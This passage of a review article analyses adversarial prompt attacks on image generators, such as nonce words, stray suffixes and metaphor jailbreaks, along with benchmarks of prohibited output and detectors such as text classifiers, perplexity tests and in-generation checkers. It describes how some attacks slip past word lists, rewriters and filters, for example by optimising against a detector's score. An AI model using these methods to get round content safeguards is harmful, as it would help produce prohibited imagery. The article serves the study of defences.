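| Bedroom | 23.3 | 23.6 | 25.0 | 26.6 |

RAt scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher than ordinary refinement for all 12 targets, including those for people. The search used only Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the prompts also worked on version 2.1, where the advantage was 0.9 to 1.5 points. The predicted quality of the pictures was also higher than with ordinary refinement.

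The bias score is hard to interpret. Ordinary refinement, which has no target, raised the scores for iPhone and Android by about 1.2 points each. The same pictures can't have shifted towards both brands, so the score must also reflect something else, perhaps how clearly the picture shows a phone. Some of RAt's gain could have the same cause. A better measure is the share of pictures that match the target more closely than its alternative. Kou and colleagues plot this and find a shift towards the target in most cases, but don't give the figures.

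The claim that users won't notice is also weakly supported, since it rests on automatic scores with no user study. One score uses the word in the prompt most closely associated with the target, which for phones may well be the user's own "phone" and not anything RAt added. Some additions look strange, such as the "nz" that RAt put between "concept art" and "artstation" in a prompt for a sketch of a phone. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that garbled strings may make users suspicious, and report that adding a fluency term made the attack less effective. However, many users of such services already expect an odd list of keywords and may not read it closely.

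### What rewriting does to adversarial text

A language model that writes the final prompt may remove adversarial text before the prompt reaches the generator. OpenAI's card doesn't report a test of this, so the effect has to be inferred from how the system works and what is known about each attack.

Odd suffixes are probably the attack most easily broken by rewriting. If a prompt asks for a black bicycle against a brick wall and ends with five stray characters, a language model is likely to describe the bicycle and the wall and drop the characters. Even if it kept some of them, the attack would probably fail, since only the full suffix worked in Zhuang and colleagues' example. Rewriting should also remove most typing errors, look-alike letters and the gibberish that PEZ produces, because those attacks depend on exact tokens.

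A nonce word such as "farpapmaripterling" has a better chance. The language model might copy it, drop it, or recognise the pieces and write "butterfly". If it writes "butterfly", the generator receives a clearer request than the user typed and produces the butterfly more reliably than it would from the nonce word. Whether this helps an attacker depends on where the operator checks the text. A word list applied only to the user's message would miss the nonce word, and the language model would then supply the forbidden term. A check on the rewritten prompt would find that term. The language model may also refuse once it has interpreted the request.

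Attacks in ordinary language should survive rewriting best. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL-E 3 were vulnerable to "visual synonyms", harmless words for something that looks like prohibited content. Such a description already makes sense, so a rewriter meant to preserve the user's meaning should leave it mostly unchanged. If a prompt is ambiguous, the rewriter might add detail that settles whether a "bat" is an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but it might choose the wrong one.

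Rewriting also makes a black-box search harder, because the same input can produce a different prompt each time. If a suffix works on half of all seeds but survives rewriting only one time in ten, it will succeed in 5% of attempts. The attacker also can't easily tell whether a failure came from the suffix or the rewriter. An attacker could search for phrases that survive rewriting, which would favour fluent text, or get the language model to pass the prompt on unchanged.

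A direct test would submit the same adversarial prompts to one generator with and without rewriting and record the text that reaches it. OpenAI notes that its API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results, so a success rate measured through one may not apply to the other. The test would be harder to run when a single model both interprets the prompt and generates the image, because there may be no separate rewritten prompt to record.

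## 2024 to 2026: whether larger and newer generators resist better

In 2022, Millière conjectured from tests of two models, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E mini, that larger generators are more vulnerable to macaronic words. He reasoned that a model trained on more captions links pictures more strongly to pieces of words from several languages.

Two models are weak evidence for a rule about size, especially when they also differ in other ways. A failure also doesn't always mean that the smaller model had learned less. For example, "Beaussoncour" made DALL-E 2 draw a historic French town, and it made DALL-E mini draw what looked like 17th-century French portraits. None of the studies discussed here includes a proper test, which would take several sizes of one generator, all trained on the same captions, and count how often each draws a butterfly for the same made-up words.

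### Macaronic words after DALL-E 2

In *MacPrompt*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the success rates that Millière's paper lacked. They used an automated search to build macaronic words for four harmless subjects and tested them on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The words for birds worked 70% of the time with one image and 94% when at least one of five images had to succeed. The corresponding rates were 86% and 98% for cats, 92% and 100% for cars, and 96% and 100% for dogs. If every bird prompt had the same 70% chance of success, the five-image rate would have been 99.8%, so some of the words must have worked much less often than others.

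Macaronic words therefore still worked on a later model, but the search had adapted them to that model, so the rates don't show whether size helped. Ye and colleagues also report success rates for prohibited content of 65% on DALL-E 3 and 96% on Doubao, a commercial service, but they don't say how many images each prompt was allowed. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same attack succeeded 42% to 56% of the time with one image and 72% to 96% with five, depending on the category. Without the image count for DALL-E 3, it could be more or less resistant than Stable Diffusion 2.1.

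The homoglyph experiments also provide some evidence against Millière's reasoning, because the multilingual CLIP model lacked the links between letters and cultures that the mostly English version had. Pieces of words carry more meaning than single letters, so the result may not apply to macaronic words. But it shows that training on more languages can weaken an accidental association as well as strengthen one.

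### More than one text encoder

Changes in how generators encode text are the most likely to affect these attacks. *Robustness in Both Domains* and *Padding Tone* (2025) list the text encoders in several models. The newer models include T5, the language model that DeepFloyd uses.

| Generator | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | One CLIP encoder of a different version |
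| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders of different sizes |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 |
| Flux | One CLIP encoder and T5 |

An attacker who wants to mislead SDXL has to find characters that affect both encoders. *Robustness in Both Domains* averaged the two encoders' similarity scores and searched for the edit that lowered the average most. The edits still degraded SDXL's images, so a second encoder of the same type is not a complete defence.

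T5 is a bigger change because it was trained on text without pictures, so any link between a fragment such as "pajar" and the look of a bird can form only when the image generator is trained. Flux's network also processes text and image together, so it can change the text vectors while it generates the picture, whereas in Stable Diffusion 1 they stay fixed after the encoder has produced them.

But Stable Diffusion 3 still uses the older CLIP encoders alongside T5. *Redefining &lt;Creative&gt; in Dictionary* (2024) left T5 out of Stable Diffusion 3 and reported no loss of performance, because its prompts were simple. "A bird on a branch" is also a simple prompt, so a nonce word that evokes a bird in CLIP may still work on Stable Diffusion 3, unless T5's encoding of the word outweighs CLIP's.

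Developers have also changed the captions used for training. Text found beside a picture on the web is often short or only loosely related to it, so OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 largely on long descriptions written by another model. Fluent English descriptions contain few foreign or misspelled words, which could weaken the associations that make macaronic words effective. Training on these descriptions could also make attacks in ordinary language more effective by teaching the generator to follow the details in a prompt. These studies don't separate the effect of captions from that of encoders or size.

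### Attacks developed on CLIP and tried on Flux

Attacks that search CLIP's embedding space often fail on Flux. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) attributed these failures to T5, using Ring-A-Bell as an example. CLIP places related words near one another, so a search for a concept's neighbours finds useful substitutes. T5's vectors represent whole sentences, and the same search returned terms with no sensible connection to the concept.

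Searching T5 directly is also slower. Its output for Flux can contain 1,048,576 numbers (256 vectors of 4,096), compared with 59,136 for CLIP. Optimising a single prompt on Flux can take more than 20 minutes.

This protects Flux only against certain attacks. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* also describes a white-box attack that restored concepts erasure was meant to remove by acting on the generator's attention to the words in the prompt. SAGE's gradient search for readable prompts worked nearly as often on DeepFloyd, which has no CLIP encoder, as on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

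Attacks in fluent language transfer between models better than gibberish. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) developed prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that describe prohibited content indirectly, then tested them on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux behind the same filters. More than half still succeeded by both of the paper's measures. The paper attributes the modest drop to differences in how well generators infer implied meaning. If so, models that infer it better should be more vulnerable to metaphor, yet both newer models resisted the attacks slightly better than Stable Diffusion 1.4. The drop may instead have occurred because the prompts were selected for success on the older model, and attacks normally lose some effectiveness when moved to another model.

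### Accuracy under attack

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several generations of models on the same altered prompts. The prompts describe harmless subjects, such as an object, a bus of a certain colour, or one object to the left of another. Most of the attacks add a suffix that brings the prompt's embedding closer to those of a different prompt and a different picture.

The researchers developed the suffixes on three surrogate models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenDalle, a public model not made by OpenAI. They kept the 2,848 prompts that had succeeded on a surrogate and tested them on other generators. Robust accuracy is the share of altered prompts whose images still show what the original prompt described. The last column of the table gives robust accuracy divided by accuracy on the unaltered prompts.

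| Generator | Unaltered prompts | Altered prompts | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 61.3% | 46.7% | 76% |
| DALL-E 3 | 80.8% | 61.4% | 76% |
| Openjourney | 63.1% | 46.2% | 73% |
| Dreamlike | 63.3% | 48.7% | 77% |
| SDXL | 70.6% | 54.0% | 76% |
| DeepFloyd | 66.1% | 46.8% | 71% |
| Flux | 77.0% | 61.6% | 80% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that DALL-E 3 is more robust than DALL-E 2. It is more accurate under attack, which is what matters to a user. But it was also more accurate without an attack, and it lost more accuracy when attacked, 19.4 points compared with 14.7. Both models kept 76% of their original accuracy. DALL-E 3's advantage thus seems to come from being more accurate in general, with no sign of extra resistance to the suffixes.

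Of all the models in the table, Flux kept the largest share of its accuracy and DeepFloyd the smallest. These are the two models known to use T5, so T5 alone does not predict how much accuracy a model keeps. Amazon's Nova Canvas had the highest robust accuracy, at 62.4%, but its loss cannot be calculated without a figure for unaltered prompts.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. DALL-E 3's accuracy on objects fell only from 90.0% to 85.0%, although all of those suffixes had worked on a surrogate model. On attributes such as colour, it fell from 98.8% to 58.6%. Accuracy fell most on attributes in all seven models. Some of that loss may be legitimate, since a generator that paints a bus blue because the suffix suggests blue could be following the altered prompt correctly. Xu and colleagues call spatial relations the most vulnerable task because accuracy was lowest there, but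 most of the models were already poor at it. DALL-E 2 got 31.8% of spatial prompts right before the attack and 26.0% after it.

The claim that prompts developed on OpenDalle transfer best has a similar problem. SDXL scored 44.4% on those prompts and 60.7% on prompts developed on Stable Diffusion 2, but most of this 16-point gap comes from the mix of tasks. The published averages imply that about 73% of the OpenDalle prompts test spatial relations, compared with about 31% of the Stable Diffusion 2 prompts. Within each task, SDXL's scores on the two sets differ by less than six points, and for objects it scored slightly higher on the OpenDalle prompts.

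All of these attacks were transferred from older or related models, so the results are weak evidence of how well Flux would resist an attacker who searches on Flux itself. The benchmark included typing errors in its tests on the surrogates but gives no separate results for them on the newer generators.

### Capability and prohibited content

A generator that follows instructions better will also follow harmful ones better, unless something prevents it. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* benchmark, Zhang and colleagues gave eight open models plain requests for prohibited content, with no attack and no filter. The table gives their risk ratios, which again allow two images per prompt. It lists the models from least to most capable, as ranked in the report on HiDream, one of the eight.

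| Generator | Average of 14 categories | Explicit sexual content | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% | 73.7% |
| PixArt | 77.4% | 20.8% | 52.9% |
| SDXL | 82.0% | 70.7% | 82.2% |
| Flux | 88.9% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 76.0% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% | 98.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% | 97.4% | 90.5% |
| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% |

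Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability raises risk. The rank correlation between the order of the models and their average ratios is 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their suggested explanation is also plausible. Older models are bad at drawing legible lettering, which logos often require, and at drawing two people in the right relation to each other, which a picture of a theft requires.

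The choice of prompts may exaggerate the effect. The researchers first ran every candidate prompt on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux and removed those that failed to produce the intended content, so they would have removed a prompt that worked only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The pattern is no weaker without Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, with a correlation of 0.94 for the other six models. But the filter could favour those models too, because prompts that work on two capable models probably work on other capable ones.

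Factors other than capability also affect the results. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced explicit sexual content more often than any newer model, and Zhang and colleagues think the developers of PixArt, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 deliberately suppressed it. PixArt has the lowest average only because of its low scores in the two sexual categories. It averages 83.6% across the other 12, compared with 76.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

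These ratios do not measure adversarial robustness. A model that draws whatever a plain prompt requests will have a high risk ratio even if it ignores a suffix of stray characters, and a weak model can have a low ratio because it draws everything badly. Stable Diffusion 3's 92.3% is evidence that it follows harmful requests when nothing filters them, but it does not show whether a small change to "a bird on a branch" would make the model draw a butterfly instead.

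### Open models and hosted systems

With safeguards, a more capable generator may not produce more harmful output. *MMDT* also includes 1,080 requests for prohibited content in three forms: plain, reworded to seem innocent, and optimised to get past filters. The table shows how often the output was harmful.

| Generator | Plain | Reworded | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 32.2% | 14.7% | 30.6% |
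| Flux | 41.9% | 18.3% | 31.7% |
| DALL-E 2 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| DALL-E 3 | 12.2% | 10.6% | 18.6% |
| Nova Canvas | 9.2% | 15.3% | 10.6% |

Flux and DALL-E 3 had similar accuracy in harmless tasks, but Flux was more than three times as likely to produce harmful content from a plain request. Flux and SDXL accepted every request, so disguising a request only made the picture less likely to show the prohibited content. On DALL-E 2, optimised prompts nearly doubled the rate of prohibited content.

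Rewording prompts raised DALL-E 3's bypass rate, the share of requests that got through, from 50.3% to 94.7%, but the share of harmful outputs fell from 12.2% to 10.6%. On Nova Canvas both rates rose, the bypass rate from 15.8% to 67.8% and harmful outputs from 9.2% to 15.3%.

### Hosted generators in 2026

The newest systems can draw readable documents, diagrams and screens, which can do harm without showing anything shocking. For example, a forged record may look like any other record. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, call this functional visual harm, meaning harm that comes from what an image helps someone do. They wrote 669 requests for such images with the help of a language model, and human reviewers checked that each had a clear harmful purpose. Requests did not have to succeed on any generator to be included, which avoids the selection problem in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*.

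Zhu and colleagues sent the requests to 11 generators from OpenAI, xAI, Google, ByteDance and Alibaba. Three language models scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the request, how fully it realised the harmful purpose and how usable it would be for that purpose.

| Generator | Refused | Match | Harm realised | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
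| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
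| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

The average refusal rate was 2.45%. GPT Image 2 refused the most requests (36 of 669) but also produced the most harmful pictures. The automatic scores agreed closely with people's ratings on 300 images, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94.

Across the 11 generators, the score for matching the request had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the score for realised harm. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable generators do more functional harm. The correlation is partly built into the test, because every request is harmful and a picture that matches the request will usually realise the harm. A measure of capability based on harmless prompts would be more independent of the harm score. The result does show that the better generators did not offset their skill by refusing much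 more often.

Dedicated safety detectors missed most of these pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. The best detected 44.0% of the harmful images and the worst 1.6%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model, detected 62.6% with a general policy and 90.8% when it checked separately for each type of harmful use. It flagged none of the harmless images, but with only 200 of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be around 1%.

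### Plain requests and adversarial technique

An attacker would rarely need an adversarial prompt for the requests in *FVH-Bench*, because about 98% of the plain ones avoided a refusal. Results differ for other subjects. Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5 rejected most of the written requests in part of the benchmark of instructions drawn on pictures, but very few of those from Zhu and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that their safeguards detect familiar categories of prohibited content but miss an ordinary-looking document with a harmful use.

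Tests with real users' prompts also suggest that plain wording often works, at least on models without strong filters. An earlier study had collected 434 prompts about harmful subjects from Lexica, a site where users share prompts. When Zhang and colleagues tested them, about 46% of the resulting images were risky, compared with 32% for a set of 4,703 prompts from the same site.

It is harder to say how people misuse the hosted services. *FVH-Bench* measures what a generator will produce when a researcher prompts it, and Zhu and colleagues caution that the benchmark's mix of requests does not reflect how often people make each kind. Estimating the share of real misuse that depends on adversarial prompts would require the services' records of the prompts that produced known harmful images, including the failed attempts that preceded them.

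## 2024 to 2026: detecting adversarial prompts and images

The operator of a hosted generator can check for an attack in the prompt text, its embeddings, the partly generated image and the finished image. A change that hides an attack from one of these checks may fail to hide it from another, or even make it easier to detect.

### Checkers that read the text

The simplest checker is a word list. A text classifier, usually a small language model such as BERT further trained on labelled examples, estimates how likely a whole prompt is to be harmful. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer moderation services that do a similar job. An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o, whether a prompt is acceptable.

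Jin and colleagues tested all of these on 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts come from MMA-Diffusion in two versions, one of which contains only dictionary words. The table shows the share of prompts each checker flagged.

| Checker | All harmful and adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts (false alarms) | Adversarial prompts | Adversarial, dictionary words only | Time per prompt |
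|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Word-Matcher (word list) | 15.6% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1 ms |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 18 ms |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | 63.5% | 2.2% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 17 ms |
| Microsoft Azure | 32.4% | 0.24% | 63.0% | 58.0% | |
| Google | 75.9% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 76.8% | |
| OpenAI moderation | 43.8% | 0.14% | 70.7% | 69.5% | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% | |
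| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 97.1% | 84.1% | |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 99.1% | 87.5% | |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 97.3% | 85.5% | |

The first column of results appears to combine harmful and adversarial prompts. The paper doesn't state this, but its accuracy figures add up only on that assumption. Another language model, Llama-Guard-3, took 1.4 seconds per prompt and flagged nothing. Its underlying scores were somewhat informative, so the problem may be the threshold or how the researchers interpreted its answers.

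A nonce word such as "farpapmaripterling" won't match any entry on a blocklist, but a classifier can still detect it. The classifier splits the word into pieces, much as the generator's own encoder does, and can respond to the contexts where those pieces usually appear or to a sequence that is rare in ordinary prompts. Searching for text that avoids listed words and still steers the generator does not make that text look normal to a classifier. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2024 survey that added noise words are easy to detect, which is true for classifiers but not for blocklists.

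The disguise can even make a prompt easier to detect. The DistilBERT checker caught 98.2% of the adversarial prompts but no more than 75.6% of the plain harmful prompts in any category. Removing the non-dictionary words lowered the detection rate of every checker in the table except the word list, and the language models' rates fell the most. GPT-4o's rate fell from 99.1% to 87.5%, so it probably relied partly on those words. But removing them may also have removed what made some of the prompts harmful, in which case GPT-4o was right to let those prompts through. Jin and colleagues don't report what images the shortened prompts produce.

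A detector's catch rate depends on what its policy covers as well as how accurate it is. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 69.7% of plain sexual prompts but 5.1% of requests for copyrighted material. Azure caught 1.3% of the copyright requests, and GPT-4o caught 88.2%. OpenAI's tool and Azure were probably not checking for copyright at all.

### What the false alarms cost

GPT-4o's 99.1% is less impressive beside its false alarms, since it also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. How much this matters depends on how rare harmful prompts are. If a share $\pi$ of all prompts is harmful, and a checker catches a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then

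$$\text{harmful share of flagged prompts}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which one in a thousand is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful prompts and 999,000 harmless ones.

| Checker | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful share of flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 908 | 548,000 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 840 | 137,000 | 0.6% |
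| Google | 759 | 96,000 | 0.8% |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | 635 | 22,000 | 2.8% |
| OpenAI moderation | 438 | 1,400 | 24% |

If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a rate chosen only for illustration, replacing OpenAI's tool with GPT-4o-mini would catch about 400 more harmful prompts and block about 136,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 340 for each extra catch. This problem is not apparent in the benchmark because more than a third of its prompts are harmful or adversarial. In that mix, 78% of GPT-4o-mini's flags were correct. Even if one prompt in ten were harmful, most of GPT-4o-mini's flags would be false alarms.

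These figures also depend on each checker's threshold. OpenAI's tool scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's tool therefore ranks prompts better, and it misses more harmful ones only because it flags so few prompts. An operator with access to the scores could lower the threshold to flag more.

The same classifier can perform very differently depending on its threshold. In Jin and colleagues' test, NSFW-Text-Classifier caught 98.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 14.6%. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of their harmless prompts. At that setting, the classifier caught 45.7% of prompts from the same attack. The two tests also used different harmless prompts, so the threshold may not explain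 the whole gap.

Detectors are more likely to flag a harmless prompt by mistake if it resembles a harmful one. Li and colleagues found that NSFW-Text-Classifier wrongly flagged 38.4% of 1,600 such prompts from the OVERT benchmark.

Delay is a smaller problem for most checkers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 2.7 seconds to generate an image on Li and colleagues' hardware, so a classifier that takes 18 milliseconds adds less than 1% to that time. A checker as slow as Llama-Guard-3 would add about 50%.

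### Perplexity tests

A perplexity test can flag gibberish without determining what image it is meant to produce. A single strange token raises perplexity less in a long prompt than in a short one, so some versions score short stretches of text separately. In the earlier example of a 40-token prompt with one very unlikely token, perplexity is 26 for the whole prompt and about 59 for a ten-token window around that token.

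*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tried the test on chatbots, both on whole prompts and in windows of ten tokens. The test caught every prompt produced by an automated search, but it also stopped about one ordinary request in ten. In the example above, that would be almost 100,000 false alarms per million prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results for Google's own chatbot. The test worked very well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones, and code, web addresses and mathematics can also set it off.

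Image prompts are often lists of keywords, so they suit the test even less. In *Erased but Exploitable* (2026), a gibberish detector flagged all of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but also 51% of the prompts in a standard set that contains no such pseudo-words. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold of 1,000 missed more than 80% of one set of fluent adversarial prompts, while a threshold of 400 did no better than guessing.

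### Image checkers

An image checker typically passes the generated image through an image encoder, often CLIP's, and classifies the resulting vector. It never receives the prompt, so it works the same way whether the attacker typed a macaronic word, added five stray characters or loaded an embedding. It can't detect a failed attack, but a failed attack produces no image that needs blocking.

An attacker can still get past an image checker by searching for images that it misclassifies, and some of SAGE's searches found such images for their own classifiers. The checker will also pass a harmless image that doesn't match the request, unless it compares the two.

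Jin and colleagues tested image checkers on 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful generated pictures, all labelled by people.

| Image checker | Harmful pictures caught | False alarms | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% | |
| Microsoft Azure | 21.4% | 0.12% | |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% | 0.14 s |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% | 12.6 s |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% | 0.20 s |
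| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% | |

GPT-4o was far better at judging pictures than prompts. It caught nearly as many harmful pictures as harmful prompts and raised about one-nineteenth as many false alarms, perhaps because a picture leaves less doubt about what a prompt might lead to. But if one picture in a thousand were harmful, it would catch 864 harmful pictures per million and wrongly flag about 29,000 harmless ones. A lower threshold would not help OpenAI's tool with pictures as it might with text, because its scores ranked harmful pictures above harmless ones only 50% of the time, no better than chance. The paper also lists Stable Diffusion's own safety checker among the tools it tested but gives no result for it.

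### Mislabelled test prompts

Many studies of filters and concept erasure use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts, each originally labelled with a harmful category. Jin and colleagues had people relabel the prompts. The annotators judged 36.3% to be safe or unrelated to image safety, and another 35.1% to concern copyright, a category the original labels lacked. The share labelled sexual fell from 17.7% to 2.6%, and the share labelled harassment from 13.3% to 0.1%.

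A test that treats every I2P prompt as harmful understates the accuracy of a good prompt checker. A checker that agreed with the annotators on every prompt would flag 63.7% of the set, and the other 36.3% would count as misses. If the operator's policy didn't cover copyright, a perfect checker would flag 28.6%.

The new labels matter less for studies that counted harmful images. ESD's reduction in explicit images, for example, doesn't depend on the prompt labels. But these counts don't measure the share of prompts that were harmful requests. The annotators put only 122 of the prompts in the sexual category, so most of the 796 explicit images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 must have come from prompts they had not labelled sexual. A prompt that reads as safe can therefore still lead to a prohibited picture, and the new labels are a better guide to what was requested than to what a weakly controlled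 generator will draw.

### Detectors that follow the computation

Some defenses check the prompt embedding, which is the text encoder's output. Latent Guard, for example, checks a learned representation of the embedding for harmful concepts, and GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the embedding into ordinary text and then checks that text. In principle, such checks would also work on embeddings supplied directly as input, but none of the studies here tests this.

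In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that embeddings still depend too much on a prompt's wording. They plotted the embeddings of plain sexual prompts and of Ring-A-Bell's disguised versions, and the two groups separated clearly, so a checker trained on the plain prompts might not recognise the disguised ones. When they plotted the denoiser's noise estimates instead, the groups overlapped. This makes sense because a denoiser drawing a butterfly has to remove noise in the shape of one, whichever words led to it.

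Yang and colleagues' detector, In-Generation Detection (IGD), feeds the noise estimate from the fifth of 50 denoising steps into a small classifier. They trained it on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs, with no adversarial prompts. It was 93.9% accurate on prompts from five attacks and 91.0% on plain prompts.

The second figure is suspiciously high. Suppose half of the plain test prompts came from I2P and half were photo captions, as in the training data. A detector that matched Jin and colleagues' labels perfectly would be right about all the captions and, by the original labels, 63.7% of the I2P prompts, so its accuracy would be 82%. IGD may score higher because seemingly safe prompts led to harmful pictures. It may also have learned to distinguish the style of pictures that AI art users request from that of everyday photographs. Testing it on harmless prompts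 from AI art users would help settle this.

Other detectors examine different parts of the computation. Wukong uses features from inside the denoiser. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a very small decoder to turn the unfinished latent into a rough picture, so one image detector can work with several generators.

Li and colleagues' detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), exploits the fact that classifier-free guidance runs the denoiser both with and without the prompt. At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it subtracts the activations $H$ of one layer in the run without the prompt from those in the run with it:

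$$D_t=H_t^{p}-H_t^{\varnothing}$$

The difference $D_t$ isolates the prompt's effect. For each channel of the layer, CSTI records the difference's average over all positions and its root mean square, which measures the size of the difference regardless of sign. If the difference is +2 at half the positions and −2 at the other half, the average is 0 but the root mean square is 2. A linear classifier then turns these numbers into a risk score.

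CSTI sets its threshold by comparing the score with those of 200 harmless prompts. At the setting Li and colleagues chose, it blocks an image if no more than 14 of those prompts score as high. Each detector handles one kind of content on one generator and is trained on 144 examples of that content and 256 harmless ones, none of them attacks.

The table shows the share of adversarial sexual prompts each detector caught in two prompt sets when it flagged 5% of harmless prompts. Z-Image is a recent generator built on a different architecture from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

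| Detector | What it reads | Ring-A-Bell, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA-Diffusion, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell, Z-Image | MMA-Diffusion, Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | Text | 26.3% | 45.7% | 26.3% | 45.7% |
| Latent Guard | Embedding | 52.4% | 56.4% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| GuardT2I | Embedding | 84.6% | 56.2% | 84.3% | 55.8% |
| IGD | Noise estimate | 97.0% | 93.8% | 77.3% | 36.9% |
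| Wukong | Denoiser features | 80.0% | 84.7% | 91.9% | 96.3% |
| CSTI | Effect of the prompt | 100% | 95.6% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

Detectors inside the generator clearly did better on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Z-Image, IGD's poor result with MMA-Diffusion may partly reflect prompts that don't work on that model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *InGuard* that prompts from this attack, which was developed on older models, produced pornographic images only 11.2% of the time on Z-Image-Turbo, a close relative. If most of the prompts fail on Z-Image too, a detector that checks the image as it forms should let most of them through. Li and colleagues would count each of these as a miss, because they treat every adversarial prompt as one to catch, whether or not it works.

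CSTI stops generating a flagged picture after step 15, which reduces the time spent on it from 2.7 to 0.8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 62 to 23 seconds on Z-Image. But if one prompt in a thousand were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 5%, about 98% of the pictures it stopped would be harmless. After Li and colleagues adapted CSTI with 200 prompts of the same kind as OVERT's difficult harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate on OVERT's prompts was 5.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. NSFW-Text-Classifier's rate was 38.4%, but it had not been adapted in this way.

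Success on attacks absent from training is good evidence that these detectors have learned more than the quirks of one attack. It is weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about them. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion were not designed to evade CSTI or IGD. Someone with a copy of the generator and the detector could include the risk score in the search, and Li and colleagues report no test of such an attack.

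### InGuard

Most detectors can only block a request. InGuard, which Wang and colleagues at Alibaba published in September 2026, also tries to repair it. It has three parts:

- A small classifier averages the text encoder's output over the prompt and grades the result as unsafe, risky or benign. InGuard blocks unsafe prompts before generation.
- For risky prompts, it alters the embedding. (Wang and colleagues call this part SAGE, but it has nothing to do with the attack of that name.)
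- Midway through generation, an image classifier adapted to latents checks what the picture is going to be.

The repair removes the part of a token's vector that points towards forbidden concepts. In a simplified case with two numbers, if the forbidden direction is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To avoid damaging borderline words, InGuard blends the old and new vectors according to how suspicious the token is, so a token on the threshold would get (1.5, 4).

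The check on the unfinished picture uses the velocity $v$ that flow-matching models predict. At time $t$, which runs from 0 for noise to 1 for the finished latent, the program can estimate the result in one step:

$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v$$

If one number in the latent is 0.3 at $t=0.4$ and its velocity is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The denoiser has already computed $v$, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. It shows a recognisable scene while the latent still looks like noise.

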